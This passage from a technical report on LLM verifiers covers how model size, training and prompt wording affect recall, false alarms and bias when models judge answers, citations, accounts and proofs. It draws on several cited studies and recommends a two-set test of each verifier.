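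This method can be worse than guessing on some multiple-choice problems. If a question has three options and the verifier always chooses a wrong one, it rejects every correct answer and accepts any wrong answer that matches its own. A wrong answer matches half the time if the wrong options are equally likely. The verifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on right and wrong answers, is then 0.25, compared with 0.50 for a coin toss. Zhou and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why verifiers scored below 0.50 on the hardest problems written in ordinary language.

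More able models were generally better verifiers, but the benefit depended on the difficulty of the problems. On mathematics problems that 40% to 50% of attempts solved, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own ability. On problems that only 10% to 30% of attempts solved, it levelled off at around 0.65. A larger model was not always more able. In the 20% to 30% range, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems, while the older but larger Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40%. Their balanced accuracy was still nearly the same, at around 0.7, because neither could solve enough of the problems to check answers to them reliably.

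On easy problems, a larger verifier can be better without being much more useful. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracy still differed by about 0.1. Balanced accuracy gives right and wrong answers equal weight, whereas on easy problems few answers are wrong. The gain formula shows how much this matters. In an invented example, a small verifier has a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, and a large one has 0.90 and 0.05:

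| Share of answers already correct | Correct among those the small verifier accepts | Correct among those the large verifier accepts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81.8% | 90.5% | 8.7 points |
| 95% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 0.6 points |

In both rows, the large verifier catches half of the errors that the small one misses. When only 5% of answers are wrong, there are few such errors to catch, so the large verifier matters less to a team that filters answers. An auditor whose job is to find the rare errors would still value its higher recall.

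The strength of the generator mainly affected missed errors. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared generators only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so a different mix of problems can't explain the gap. They also had a model check 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic slips and missing conclusions, and found fewer of these surface errors as generators became stronger. A strong generator more often makes an early mistake and then reasons consistently from it, so a verifier has to redo the work to find the error, and may repeat the mistake. Wrong answer keys may exaggerate the gap. They cause correct answers to be counted as errors, and these would make up a larger share of a strong generator's few recorded errors.

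Zhou and colleagues also measured the loss from replacing GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as the verifier. The loss was small on very easy problems, on very hard ones and on answers from strong generators, mainly because neither verifier improved the pool of accepted answers much in those cases. The gains were about 10 points at most.

The same patterns appeared in Qwen3-235B, which is more than three times as large as the largest open model in the main study. It accepted more correct answers on easier problems and caught fewer errors from stronger generators. The study defined difficulty relative to its 15 models, and newer models solve many of the problems it counted as hard. A current verifier would probably reach its limit on harder problems, so the study's difficulty ranges should not guide a choice of model today. The effect of generator strength will probably last longer, because generators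 are improving too.

### Where size predicted little

Relevance judging gives less support to larger models. The task is to decide whether a document answers a search query, and search researchers use the labels to compare search engines. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, compared five general models with human labels from a 2020 search competition. They used two prompts, each with and without eight labelled examples. Agreement is given as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. Without examples, the results were:

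| Model | Parameters | Alpha, first prompt | Alpha, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 | 14B | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-Next | 80B | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| GPT-OSS | 120B | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 229B | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | Not published | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The 14B model matched the 229B model under one prompt and fell well behind it under the other. GPT-4o had the lowest agreement under the first prompt and the highest under the second. Gienapp and colleagues found no clear advantage for larger models or for models trained to reason at length. They suggest that judging relevance may depend more on calibration than on reasoning, since the models marked far more documents as relevant than the human assessors did.

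This is weaker evidence against size than it looks, because alpha falls both when a model discriminates poorly and when its threshold for relevance differs from the assessor's. A large model that ranks documents very well but counts too many as relevant will have a low alpha. The large effect of the prompt is consistent with threshold differences causing much of the disagreement, but separating the two causes would require recall and false-alarm rates for each model. The result does show that a team can pay for a much larger verifier and get no better labels if nobody has checked its threshold.

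The models differ in more than size. They come from four developers, and Qwen3-Next uses only about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token. Comparing models from one family would be a fairer test of size.

Yin (2026), in *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints*, tested the 0.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5. Three of the tasks left out evidence that the model needed, for instance by asking what had gone wrong in an experiment without describing it. The instructions were to ask for the missing evidence and withhold a conclusion until it was provided. When the model asked, it received a fixed reply that no more information was available and that it should finish the task anyway. The 7B model still withheld a conclusion in 11 of 15 attempts, the 14B model in none and the 32B model in 5. Before collecting the data, Yin had predicted that the 32B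 model would do so at least 70% of the time.

These results are only loosely relevant to a verifier that gives a yes-or-no label. The test measures whether a model withholds judgement under pressure, which is closer to measuring its bias toward one answer than its ability to tell cases apart. The test used three tasks with five attempts each, and two other AI models scored the responses. The 32B model ran in a compressed form and the 14B model had a shorter limit on text length, so size was not the only difference. Still, a fall from 11 to 0 within one family is a good reason not to assume that a model between two tested sizes will show intermediate behaviour.

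Yin's other three tasks supplied enough evidence to judge a flawed report, and one of the prompts laid out a seven-step checking procedure. With that prompt, the models from 3B upwards produced the expected section headings in all 60 attempts, but only one attempt contained a diagnostic check that met the study's criterion. With a plain prompt, they produced no headings, and again only one attempt contained such a check. The criterion was strict, and some responses that failed it still contained sound criticism. A well-organised explanation from a small or larger verifier is therefore poor evidence that it carried out the check.

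### Small verifiers trained for one task

A small model can do much better when it is trained for the particular judgement. Gienapp and colleagues took monoT5, a small model built to rank search results, and trained a separate version for each search topic on 64 to 256 human labels. Agreement with the human labels rose to between 0.81 and 0.88, compared with 0.58 for the best general model with eight labelled examples in its prompt.

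The trained models saw at least eight times as many human labels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Each also learned one assessor's idea of relevance for one topic, and the authors rule out using it on any other. In a test on an older collection, whose documents were less like those monoT5 was first trained on, average precision was only about 0.70 to 0.75. This approach suits a team with a stable definition, a steady supply of similar items and some human labels. It is much less suitable when the definition or the type of text keeps changing, because each change may require new labels and retraining.

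Small general models without such training often make poor judges. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared asking a model to choose among several answers to the same question with taking the most common answer. For models below 7B, judging was significantly worse than voting in all four settings. At 7B, judging was 2.0 and 1.3 points worse on two mathematics benchmarks, but each test had 150 questions and both intervals included zero. The paper notes that earlier researchers had trained a verifier of about this size that beat voting, and concludes that the training probably made the verifier worthwhile. That is plausible, though it compares results from separate studies.

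The students' pairs and these voting tests both show a clear improvement at seven billion parameters, but they don't establish that size as a general minimum. Both used Qwen2.5 models (at 7B, in the voting tests) and mostly mathematical text. A newer 3B model may be more capable than an older 7B one, and the monoT5 result shows that training can matter more than size or age.

### The cost of a label

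Fu and colleagues report that verification by the 72B model took 14 hours on eight graphics processors (GPUs), or 112 GPU-hours. The model labelled roughly 815,000 pairs, at about half a GPU-second each. Verification took a quarter of the pipeline's 448 GPU-hours, and writing the original responses took 280.

A model's compute per token grows roughly in proportion to its parameter count, so the 7B model might have done the work with a tenth of the GPU time. For 100,000 pairs, this would save about 12 GPU-hours. If the error rates from the students' pairs held and 24.8% of the pairs diverged, using the smaller model would also add about 4,600 false alarms and 740 missed divergences. The saving looks small for a training set that a team builds once, but it would matter more for a verifier that runs on every answer a service produces.

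Parameter count is only a rough guide to the memory and computation a verifier needs. A model like Qwen3-Next needs enough memory for all 80 billion parameters but does about as much computation per token as a much smaller model. Computation also grows with output length, so a verifier that reasons for a thousand tokens before giving its label can use more than a larger one that answers in a sentence.

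Most of the work in training a verifier for one task may be human labelling. The monoT5 versions can run on consumer hardware, but Gienapp and colleagues recommend 100 to 200 labelled documents per topic. Labelling 128 documents for each of the 54 topics in their main comparison would take about 6,900 human judgements. A general model needs no training labels, but both kinds of model need a reference set for testing.

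A team can also use more than one size. *Routing and Reasoned Evaluation with Large Language Models* describes a system that chooses an evaluator for each item according to its difficulty, within limits on accuracy, delay and cost. Zhou and colleagues found that a more able verifier helped most on items of medium difficulty, which suggests sending those items to the larger model. They repeated their main analyses with an estimate of difficulty that needs no answer key, so a system could apply such a rule to new items. The rule should also depend on which model wrote the answer, because verifiers of every size they tested can miss a fluent wrong answer from a strong generator, even on an easy problem.

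## Testing which way a model leans

Verifiers that discriminate equally well can lean in opposite directions, one toward missing divergences and the other toward false alarms. Model size is a poor guide to the direction, so a team has to measure it on the kind of item it needs to verify.

### Similar discrimination, opposite errors

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested whether models could detect planted errors in the accounts of 43 large US companies. Each faulty set of accounts had one altered figure. For example, net income on the income statement might no longer match net income on the cash flow statement. The models were given a list of relationships to check and labelled each of 43 clean and 62 faulty sets consistent or inconsistent.

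Nine of the fourteen complete runs flagged 95% to 100% of the clean accounts. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the earlier formulas to the published rates, and are blank where a rate is 0% or 100%.

| Model | Recall | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | | |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% | 0.81 | +0.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
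| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% | 0.86 | −1.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% | 0.15 | −1.06 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% | 0.46 | −1.91 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% | | |
| Seven other runs | 100% | 100% | | |

Qwen 3 235B and Gemma 3 27B have nearly equal, low d′, even though Qwen's recall is much higher. If Qwen's threshold moved to Gemma's criterion, its recall would fall to about 51% and its false-alarm rate to about 20%, both almost the same as Gemma's.

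With so few accounts, each of these two d′ values has a standard error of about 0.3, so the true difference in discrimination between the models could be larger than the measured one. The gap in c is much more certain, at 1.49 with a standard error of about 0.2.

The near-equality also depends on how the planted errors looked. Altering a figure by a percentage often left stray decimals, such as $534.66 million in accounts otherwise given in whole millions, which a model could spot without checking any sums. When Panda rounded the altered figures, Claude Sonnet 4's recall fell from 100% to 79.0% and Qwen's from 93.5% to 83.9%, while Llama 4 Maverick's stayed the same. Qwen's false-alarm rate remained at 74.4%, so its d′ fell to about 0.33. Nobody retested Gemma, which may now discriminate better than Qwen.

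The study is also limited by having one author, using one prompt for the main comparison, and having each model label each set of accounts only once. Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms on the 43 clean sets, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 8.2%. The results are better evidence that models' leanings vary widely than of how any one model would perform elsewhere.

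The citation benchmark of Kim and colleagues shows the same pattern on a larger sample, with 606 hallucinated and 513 valid references. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1, compared earlier, turn out to be the two ends of a series:

| Model | Recall | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.500 | 0.100 | 1.28 | +0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.614 | 0.146 | 1.34 | +0.38 |
| Mistral Large | 0.716 | 0.250 | 1.25 | +0.05 |
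| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 | 1.21 | −0.38 |

The d′ values, again calculated from the published rates, have standard errors of about 0.1 or less. These four models from four companies differ little in how well they tell real references from invented ones, but their false-alarm rates differ fourfold.

Kim and colleagues also measured how often pairs of verifiers gave the same label. They divided twelve models into a precision group, with false-alarm rates below 0.3, and a recall group, with rates above 0.3. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.54 for pairs in the same group and 0.34 for pairs in different groups. GPT-5.1 was an exception and agreed about equally with both groups.

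Low agreement across the groups can reflect differences in how readily the models flag entries rather than conflicting judgments of the same references. The lowest kappa, 0.15, was between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their published rates imply that DeepSeek flagged about 82% of all entries and Gemini about 27%. At those rates, kappa could not exceed about 0.16 even if DeepSeek had flagged every entry that Gemini did. The observed kappa is close to that maximum, so DeepSeek must have flagged nearly all of the roughly 300 entries that Gemini flagged, plus about 600 more. Gemini also discriminated better (d′ of 1.59 against 0.82), but most of their disagreement comes from the difference in flag rates.

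### When a verifier flags everything

Seven runs in the accounts study flagged all 105 sets, so their detection and false-alarm rates were both 100%. These rates are consistent with an extreme leaning but don't establish one. A model that couldn't tell divergent sets from consistent ones would produce the same rates as a model that could tell them apart well but had a very low threshold for flagging.

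The models' explanations give a better idea of what causes the false alarms. Panda sorted GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that 39 pointed to real but harmless discrepancies. The accounts were simplified and left out many lines. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 correctly added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then flagged the $35.0 billion total for current assets as inconsistent. The other $16.8 billion was in current assets that the simplified accounts didn't list. The prompt may have encouraged this mistake, because its checklist gave simplified subtotals without warning that lines could be missing.

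An ordinary program had the same problem. It raised no false alarms but missed about half of the planted errors when it checked 15 relationships that always hold in the clean data. Panda then extended it to 30 relationships, including some that the missing lines break, and it caught every error but also flagged every clean set.

A stricter threshold might therefore not help these verifiers much. If a model treats a larger discrepancy as stronger evidence of an error, it will rank a gap of $16.8 billion from omitted lines above a planted error of 0.5%, so raising the threshold will make it miss the planted errors before it stops flagging the gap. Showing the model the missing lines, or telling it that they are missing, addresses the cause of these false alarms. Panda wrote a prompt that tells the model lines are missing but did not test it across the models.

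### Size and version as guides

Kim and colleagues ran four sizes of Qwen3 with the same prompt, settings and provider, which isolates the effect of size better than comparing models from different companies.

| Model | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.975 | 0.940 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.977 | 0.949 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.990 | 0.979 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.975 | 0.947 |

An eightfold increase in size made almost no difference, and the 14B model was the most extreme. The much larger Qwen3-235B flagged fewer valid references (53%), but it was also a later release from a different provider. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 44%, compared with 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

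Those last comparisons fit the finding of Lu and colleagues that larger verifiers within a family reject fewer correct answers. But in the company accounts, the 235B Qwen model flagged over three times as many clean sets as the 27B Gemma. On the students' pairs in the R2R study, the 3B model was the one that leaned towards passing, while the small Qwen3 models here flagged nearly everything. A small model that can't do a task well may default to either label.

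Newer versions are no easier to predict. Claude Sonnet 4 passed all 43 clean sets of accounts, and its successor Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged all 43 with the same prompt. Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPSCIVERIFY*, found a smaller change between two OpenAI models. They gave each model a claim and the abstract of the paper it cited. The model then had to decide whether the abstract supported the claim, contradicted it or gave too little information. On 565 such items, the results for three of the models were:

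| Model | Supported claims labelled correctly | Contradicted | Too little information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81% | 86% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | not stated | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 90% | 56% |

GPT-5.4 labelled a third of the supported claims "too little information". Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned the other way. Of the claims for which the abstract gave too little information, it labelled 34% "supported".

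A three-way choice has no single d′ or c, but counting every claim that the abstract doesn't support as a case to find reduces it to two labels. GPT-5.4 then has a false-alarm rate of 38%, twice GPT-4's 19%. Sadeghi and colleagues call GPT-5.4 conservative because it tends not to confirm claims. In the citation benchmark, "conservative" describes models with the opposite leaning, which tend not to flag references, so the word is of little use without the two error rates.

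Sadeghi and colleagues used GPT-5.4's caution in a two-stage system. GPT-5.4 read the abstract first, and when it found too little information there, GPT-4 judged passages from the full paper. The system scored 86.7 on their main measure, compared with 82.2 for GPT-4 with abstracts alone. The test had only 91 items, so the gain amounts to about four items.

Even the same model name can hide a change. Kim and colleagues tested two Anthropic models through the same intermediary in May and September 2026:

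| Model | Recall, 5 May | False-alarm rate, 5 May | Recall, 2 September | False-alarm rate, 2 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.752 | 0.072 | 0.906 | 0.154 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.781 | 0.127 | 0.916 | 0.161 |

For Opus 4.7, c moved from about +0.39 to −0.15, while d′ rose only from 2.14 to 2.34. Most of its higher recall therefore came from flagging more readily. At a base rate of 2%, its precision would have fallen from about 18% to 11%. The shift could come from the model itself or from how the intermediary served it, but a user would get more false alarms either way.

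### Leaning also depends on the task

Two models appear in all three studies, so their false-alarm rates can be compared across tasks:

| Model | Clean accounts flagged | Valid references flagged | Supported claims not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 23% | 38% |

Both the prompts and the tasks differed, so these figures can't separate their effects. They do show why we shouldn't assume that a model that is strict or lenient on one task will be the same on another. The results on the accounts alone would suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejects almost anything, but its main fault with scientific claims was accepting too much.

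Training a verifier for one task might be expected to give it a more predictable leaning. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyBench*, compared specialised verifiers with general models on answers to difficult questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. They concluded that specialised verifiers are strict and general models more inclusive. Their positive class is a response that matches the reference answer, and 45% of the responses do. Their recall is therefore the share of correct answers accepted, or 1 − F in the terms used here. The share of wrong answers caught follows from their accuracy figures, with a for the share of answers that are correct:

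R = (accuracy − a(1 − F)) / (1 − a)

Two verifiers can be almost equally accurate but lean different ways. When the verifiers saw the full response and had room to reason, the general model Qwen3-14B was right 91.1% of the time and the specialised xVerify-9B-C 90.9%. Qwen3-14B rejected 6% of correct answers and, by the formula, caught about 89% of wrong ones. xVerify-9B-C either rejected 11% of correct answers and caught about 93% of wrong ones, or rejected 15% and caught about 96%. We can't tell which because the recall figures for the smallest and largest xVerify models are swapped between two of the published tables, so one table probably has them in the wrong rows.

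Not every specialised verifier was strict. General-verify accepted 93% of correct answers, but its overall accuracy was 79.0%, so it must have caught only about two-thirds of the wrong ones. A team that buys or trains a specialised verifier still needs to test which errors it makes. Size was again a poor guide among the general models. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B had almost the same accuracy and recall, and the 14B model did better than both on each measure.

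### The two-set test

The test needs one set of items known to be neutral and another known to be divergent. Scoring the two sets separately can reveal a lean that overall accuracy hides when one kind of item is much more common. In Panda's full collection, 97.8% of the accounts were faulty, so a verifier that flagged every account would have been 97.8% accurate.

1. **Collect the items.** Both sets should come from the material the verifier will handle, and pairs on which all annotators agreed are a good source. The neutral set should include harmless items that are easy to mistake for errors, such as summaries with details left out or references too recent for the model to know. With 200 items in each set, the standard error of either rate is at most 3.5 percentage points.
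2. **Run the verifier as in normal use.** The prompt, settings, provider and input format should all match. Each item should go in a separate call, so that the model can't guess its label from the items around it.
3. **Count flags, passes and failures separately.** In one of the citation tests, 180 of DeepSeek-R1's 831 calls failed. Leaving them out gave a recall of 0.809, whereas counting them as passes would have given 0.644.
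4. **Calculate both rates, then d′ and c.** Neither rate reveals a leaning without the other.
5. **Repeat the run with nothing changed.** Some hosted models vary even at settings meant to make them repeatable. The second run shows how many labels change by chance.

If recall and the false-alarm rate are both high but well apart, the verifier discriminates and leans towards flagging. If both are low but well apart, it still discriminates but leans towards passing. If the rates are close together, it discriminates poorly, whether they are high or low. When the rates are both near 0% or both near 100%, the test can't separate the verifier's lean from its ability to discriminate, and the next step is to read its explanations or try another prompt.

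A new version of the verifier should be tested on the same items as the old one. Suppose the new version flags g neutral items that the old one passed, and passes h that the old one flagged. With n neutral items, the false-alarm rate has changed by (g − h)/n. If only chance were involved, the standard error of that change would be about √(g + h)/n. In an invented example with 200 neutral items, 20 new false alarms and 3 old ones removed raise the rate by 8.5 points, or about 3.5 standard errors. The same calculation on the divergent set gives the change in recall. If both rates rise, the verifier has probably become more likely to flag items in general. If false alarms rise while recall falls, it has become worse at distinguishing divergent items from neutral ones.

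Panda recommends retesting whenever the model, the means of access or the reasoning setting changes. Regular retests on a fixed schedule are also needed, because a provider can change the model it serves under the same name. Claude Opus 4.7 had a false-alarm rate of 0.072 on 5 May and about 0.16 in a run by Kim and colleagues on 30 May. They estimate that checking a thousand references with that model costs $5, so a test with 200 items in each set would cost about $2.

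## Writing the prompt and measuring its bias

Rewording the prompt is a much easier way to change a verifier's bias than switching models. Fu and colleagues print their full prompt, so a reader can check which way each part might push the verdict on a doubtful pair.

### The R2R verifier prompt

The prompt begins with the task of deciding whether the difference between two sentences affects their meaning, reasoning, logic or conclusions. Markers enclose the token where the sentences diverge. The prompt then gives criteria for each label, an instruction to include a brief explanation, and two worked examples. It ends with the pair to judge and the text that precedes the pair.

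The verifier should output 1, for divergent, in any of these cases:

- The difference changes the meaning, reasoning, logic or conclusions.
- It introduces new information, shifts the focus or contradicts earlier facts.
- The sentences follow different reasoning paths or focus on different aspects.

It should output 0, for neutral, if the difference is superficial, both sentences follow the same reasoning path, or both lead to the same conclusion.

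These criteria overlap, because two sentences that reach the same conclusion by different routes meet one criterion for each label. The second example settles some of these cases. Its two sentences propose integration by parts and substitution, and the label is 1, although both methods would give the same integral if both worked.

The first example contradicts the criteria. One sentence gives the ratio of adults to total people as "now 11/25", and the other adds that the ratio was 5/12 before and that 50 people joined. Under the second criterion, new information should be labeled 1, but the example is labeled 0. Both facts may have appeared in the original problem, in which case they would not be new, but the example includes no context to show this. A verifier that follows the example will pass pairs in which one sentence adds detail, even though the criteria require flagging them.

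The explanation printed with that example may do more harm than the label. It covers only the change from "is" to "changed", not the rest of the sentence. A model that imitates it will judge the marked word alone, and a single word seldom looks important. In the pair about 9999², the swapped token mattered because of how the sentence continued.

Other parts of the prompt could also affect doubtful pairs:

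| Part of the prompt | Likely push | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Shifts focus" and "different aspects" as grounds for a 1 | Towards divergent | Almost any rewording changes the emphasis a little |
| "Same" and "Different" as headings of the examples | Towards divergent | Every pair the verifier sees differs in some way |
| "Same conclusion" as a ground for a 0 | Towards neutral | Single sentences in the middle of a solution often have no conclusion to compare |
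| No rule for doubtful pairs | Depends on the model | Each model falls back on its own default |

All of these are guesses from reading the prompt. Fu and colleagues don't report removing any part to see what changed.

The prompt also asks for the label before the explanation. A language model writes one token at a time, so the explanation can't influence a label that comes before it. Qwen2.5-72B, the verifier in the study, doesn't generate hidden reasoning before it answers, so its label depends on what it computes while reading the prompt. This probably reduces discrimination more than it shifts the bias, since the order doesn't favour either label. A team that never reads the explanations could stop the model after the first token and get the same labels with less computing.

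By contrast, the verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The reasoning can then affect the verdict, but it may not. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) examined the written reasoning of three models under several kinds of prompt, some asking for the verdict first and others for the explanation first. The models had often taken a side within the first third of their analysis, and their later checking was often shallow. Alibaba's QwQ-32B did this most and Anthropic's Claude least. The tendency may be weaker in a verifier, because comparing two sentences leaves less room for a first impression than judging a moral dilemma does.

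### Testing a prompt that pushes towards flagging

Fu and colleagues tuned the prompt for the 72B model. They suggest that smaller verifiers would have higher recall if the prompt told them to label ambiguous cases "divergent", but they report no measurements of this. The results on the students' pairs make this plausible for the 3B model, the only one of the three that leaned towards passing pairs under majority truth.

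Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) come close to a test in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*. They used proofs that models had written for Olympiad-level problems and that human experts had graded, and counted a proof as correct only if it had full marks. The verifiers were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models with 20 to 122 billion parameters. Each judged the proofs under three prompts: one with minimal grading instructions, one with a points rubric, and one, called GIMO, that required a strict check of every step.

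The GIMO prompt made most models accept almost no flawed proofs, but it also made them reject many correct ones. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort had the largest drop in balanced accuracy, 27.3%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall (R) and 1 − F, where F is the false-alarm rate. If the drop is in percentage points and recall did not fall, F must have risen by at least 54.6 points.

A loss of accuracy this large doesn't prove that the model became worse at telling correct proofs from flawed ones. For example, a hypothetical verifier with a d′ of 2.3 and no bias toward either verdict has a balanced accuracy of 0.87. If its threshold drops until it flags 80% of correct proofs, its recall passes 0.99 and its balanced accuracy falls to 0.60, with d′ unchanged. Naik and colleagues suggest instead that checking step by step may lead a model to miss how the whole proof resolves a local gap,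 which would be a real loss of discrimination. Panda's checklist may have caused a similar problem with company accounts. Balanced accuracy alone can't separate these explanations, but the recall and false-alarm rate for each model and prompt would help.

Under all three prompts, the smaller models accepted more flawed proofs than the two frontier models did. On average, their miss rate was 13.3 points higher and their false-alarm rate only 1.1 points higher. This supports the idea that small verifiers mainly need more recall, at least for proofs. It doesn't hold for every task, since the small Qwen3 models that Kim and colleagues tested on citations flagged nearly everything, and an inclusive prompt could only have made them worse.

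A verifier that calls most proofs wrong will catch most wrong proofs, even if it doesn't find the mistake in any of them. Naik and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5 Mini 140 flawed proofs, with the correct proof and grading rubric for each, and had it locate the errors. They checked 15 of its annotations themselves. They then had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write and refine prompts to help OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B find as many of the annotated errors as possible.

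No single prompt led the model to the right error in all 140 proofs. The strictest, Extreme Skeptic, did so in 108. Twelve prompts together covered all but three, but some of them rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs when used alone. Two of the twelve, Strict Grader and False Lemma Verifier, disagreed on 51% of the problems. A difference in strictness alone could produce a disagreement that large, with the stricter prompt flagging everything the other flagged and more, but the prompts also direct the model to look for different faults.

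The models often filled a gap in a proof with their own argument and then approved the proof. The Proof Repair prompt makes use of this mistake by telling the model to write out any repair and to reject the proof if the repair is more than trivial. This gives the model a better way to collect evidence, whereas "be strict" only lowers the amount of evidence it needs to reject a proof. A verifier of paired sentences could likewise list what each sentence asserts before comparing them, though nobody has tested that on the R2R pairs.

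With the same twelve prompts, GPT-OSS-20B found 137 of the 140 errors but Qwen3.5-35B found only 90, so Fu and colleagues were right to worry about using a prompt with a model other than the one they had tuned it for.

In a second search, Naik and colleagues looked for prompts that would also accept correct proofs. The resulting method calls the model twelve times per proof, five times with a general prompt and seven with specialised ones, and accepts the proof if at least eight of the verdicts are positive. It had lower rates of both errors than each model's best single prompt, so it was better at telling correct proofs from incorrect ones. On one of the three datasets, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2%. Part of the gain may come from judging each proof twelve times, which averages out chance errors but uses about twelve times as much compute as a single call.

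### Criteria that differ from the annotators'

Some apparent bias comes from a mismatch between the prompt and the reference labels. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) had models judge whether sources supported the claims in AI-written search answers, using a prompt that included a category for overstated claims. Of the 102 claims that the first human annotator labelled, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 that the annotator accepted. The paper attributes this to the model applying the written criterion more strictly than the annotator did in borderline cases.

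Measured against the second annotator's labels for 101 other claims, GPT-5.2 missed only one of 46 unsupported claims, and GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash raised between three and five false alarms on the 55 supported ones. Some of the difference from the first annotator's results could come from the claims rather than the annotators. But the same model with the same prompt can appear strict or well balanced depending on who supplied the labels. Softening the prompt to match the first annotator would be a mistake if the team wanted overstated claims flagged. Anyone planning to reword a prompt to reduce false alarms should first read them and decide whether the model or the label was wrong.

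### Sixty judge designs on 600 answers

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) measured how prompt detail affects ten current models used as judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on many subjects. Each judge saw the question, Gemini's answer and the verified correct answer, and returned "true" or "false".

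Combining the ten models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort gave 60 designs. The shortest prompt had a minimal instruction. The middle one had more detailed instructions and four examples. The longest had a list of principles, a five-step procedure and 14 examples.

Each prompt therefore produced 12,000 verdicts. The study reports accuracy, the number of errors and "leniency", the share of errors that are wrongly accepted answers. Leniency was 81.3% with the shortest prompt, 73.3% with the middle one and 52.4% with the longest. The last two columns below are calculated from these figures.

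| Prompt | Accuracy | Errors | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 96.6% | 406 | 330 | 76 |
| Middle | 96.8% | 386 | 283 | 103 |
| Longest | 96.0% | 475 | 249 | 226 |

Changing the prompt hardly affected accuracy, but it did change which errors the verifier made. With the longest prompt, the verifier accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than with the shortest and rejected three times as many correct ones.

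Length may not fully explain this shift, because the longest prompt also contains stricter rules. A single critical error makes the whole response false, even if the final answer looks plausible, and the judge must check that the reasoning is sound even when the final answer matches. A response with the right answer and a flawed derivation could thus be correct under a plain instruction and false under this one. Part of the shift may therefore reflect a new definition of the label rather than a new threshold for the old one. A long prompt full of lenient rules might well have moved the errors the other way.

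#### How the labels affect the result

The study counts errors against labels that come partly from the judges it tests. When at least 90% of the 60 judge designs gave the same verdict on an answer, the study used that verdict as the label. All 60 agreed on 429 answers, and at least 90% agreed on another 124. People labeled only the remaining 47, which the study calls ambiguous.

On an answer with near-unanimous agreement, at most six designs dissent, and the study counts each dissent as an error. If six designs with the longest prompt rejected an answer because of a real flaw in its reasoning, the study would count six errors. Of the 150 extra wrong rejections in the table, about 125 fell on these 124 near-unanimous answers, and some of those may not be mistakes.

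The 47 ambiguous answers give a fairer comparison because people resolved them. On these answers, the longest prompt was more accurate, at 66.3% against 61.8%. Wrong acceptances fell from about 297 to 229, and wrong rejections rose only from 62 to 87.

A rough calculation separates leaning from discrimination on these 47 ambiguous answers. The paper's summary doesn't say how many of them were wrong, but it must be at least 31, because Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted about 181 wrong ones over its six designs. If 35 were wrong, discrimination (d′) is 0.84 with the shortest prompt and 0.80 with the longest, while leaning (c) moves from +0.23 to −0.05. If 31 were wrong, d′ is 0.92 and 0.94. The longer prompt therefore seems to have changed the leaning on these hardest cases but barely affected discrimination, which was poor throughout. These figures pool ten models, so they describe an average.

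#### Differences between the models

The models reacted to the prompt in several different ways, which the average does not show. Each model gave 1,200 verdicts per prompt, and the counts below again come from the published error totals and leniency.

| Model | Wrong accepted, shortest prompt | Wrong accepted, longest | Correct rejected, shortest | Correct rejected, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
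| gpt-oss 120b | 16 | 4 | 9 | 25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31 | 18 | 7 | 18 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 30 | 17 | 6 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74 | 61 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19 | 22 | 4 | 54 |
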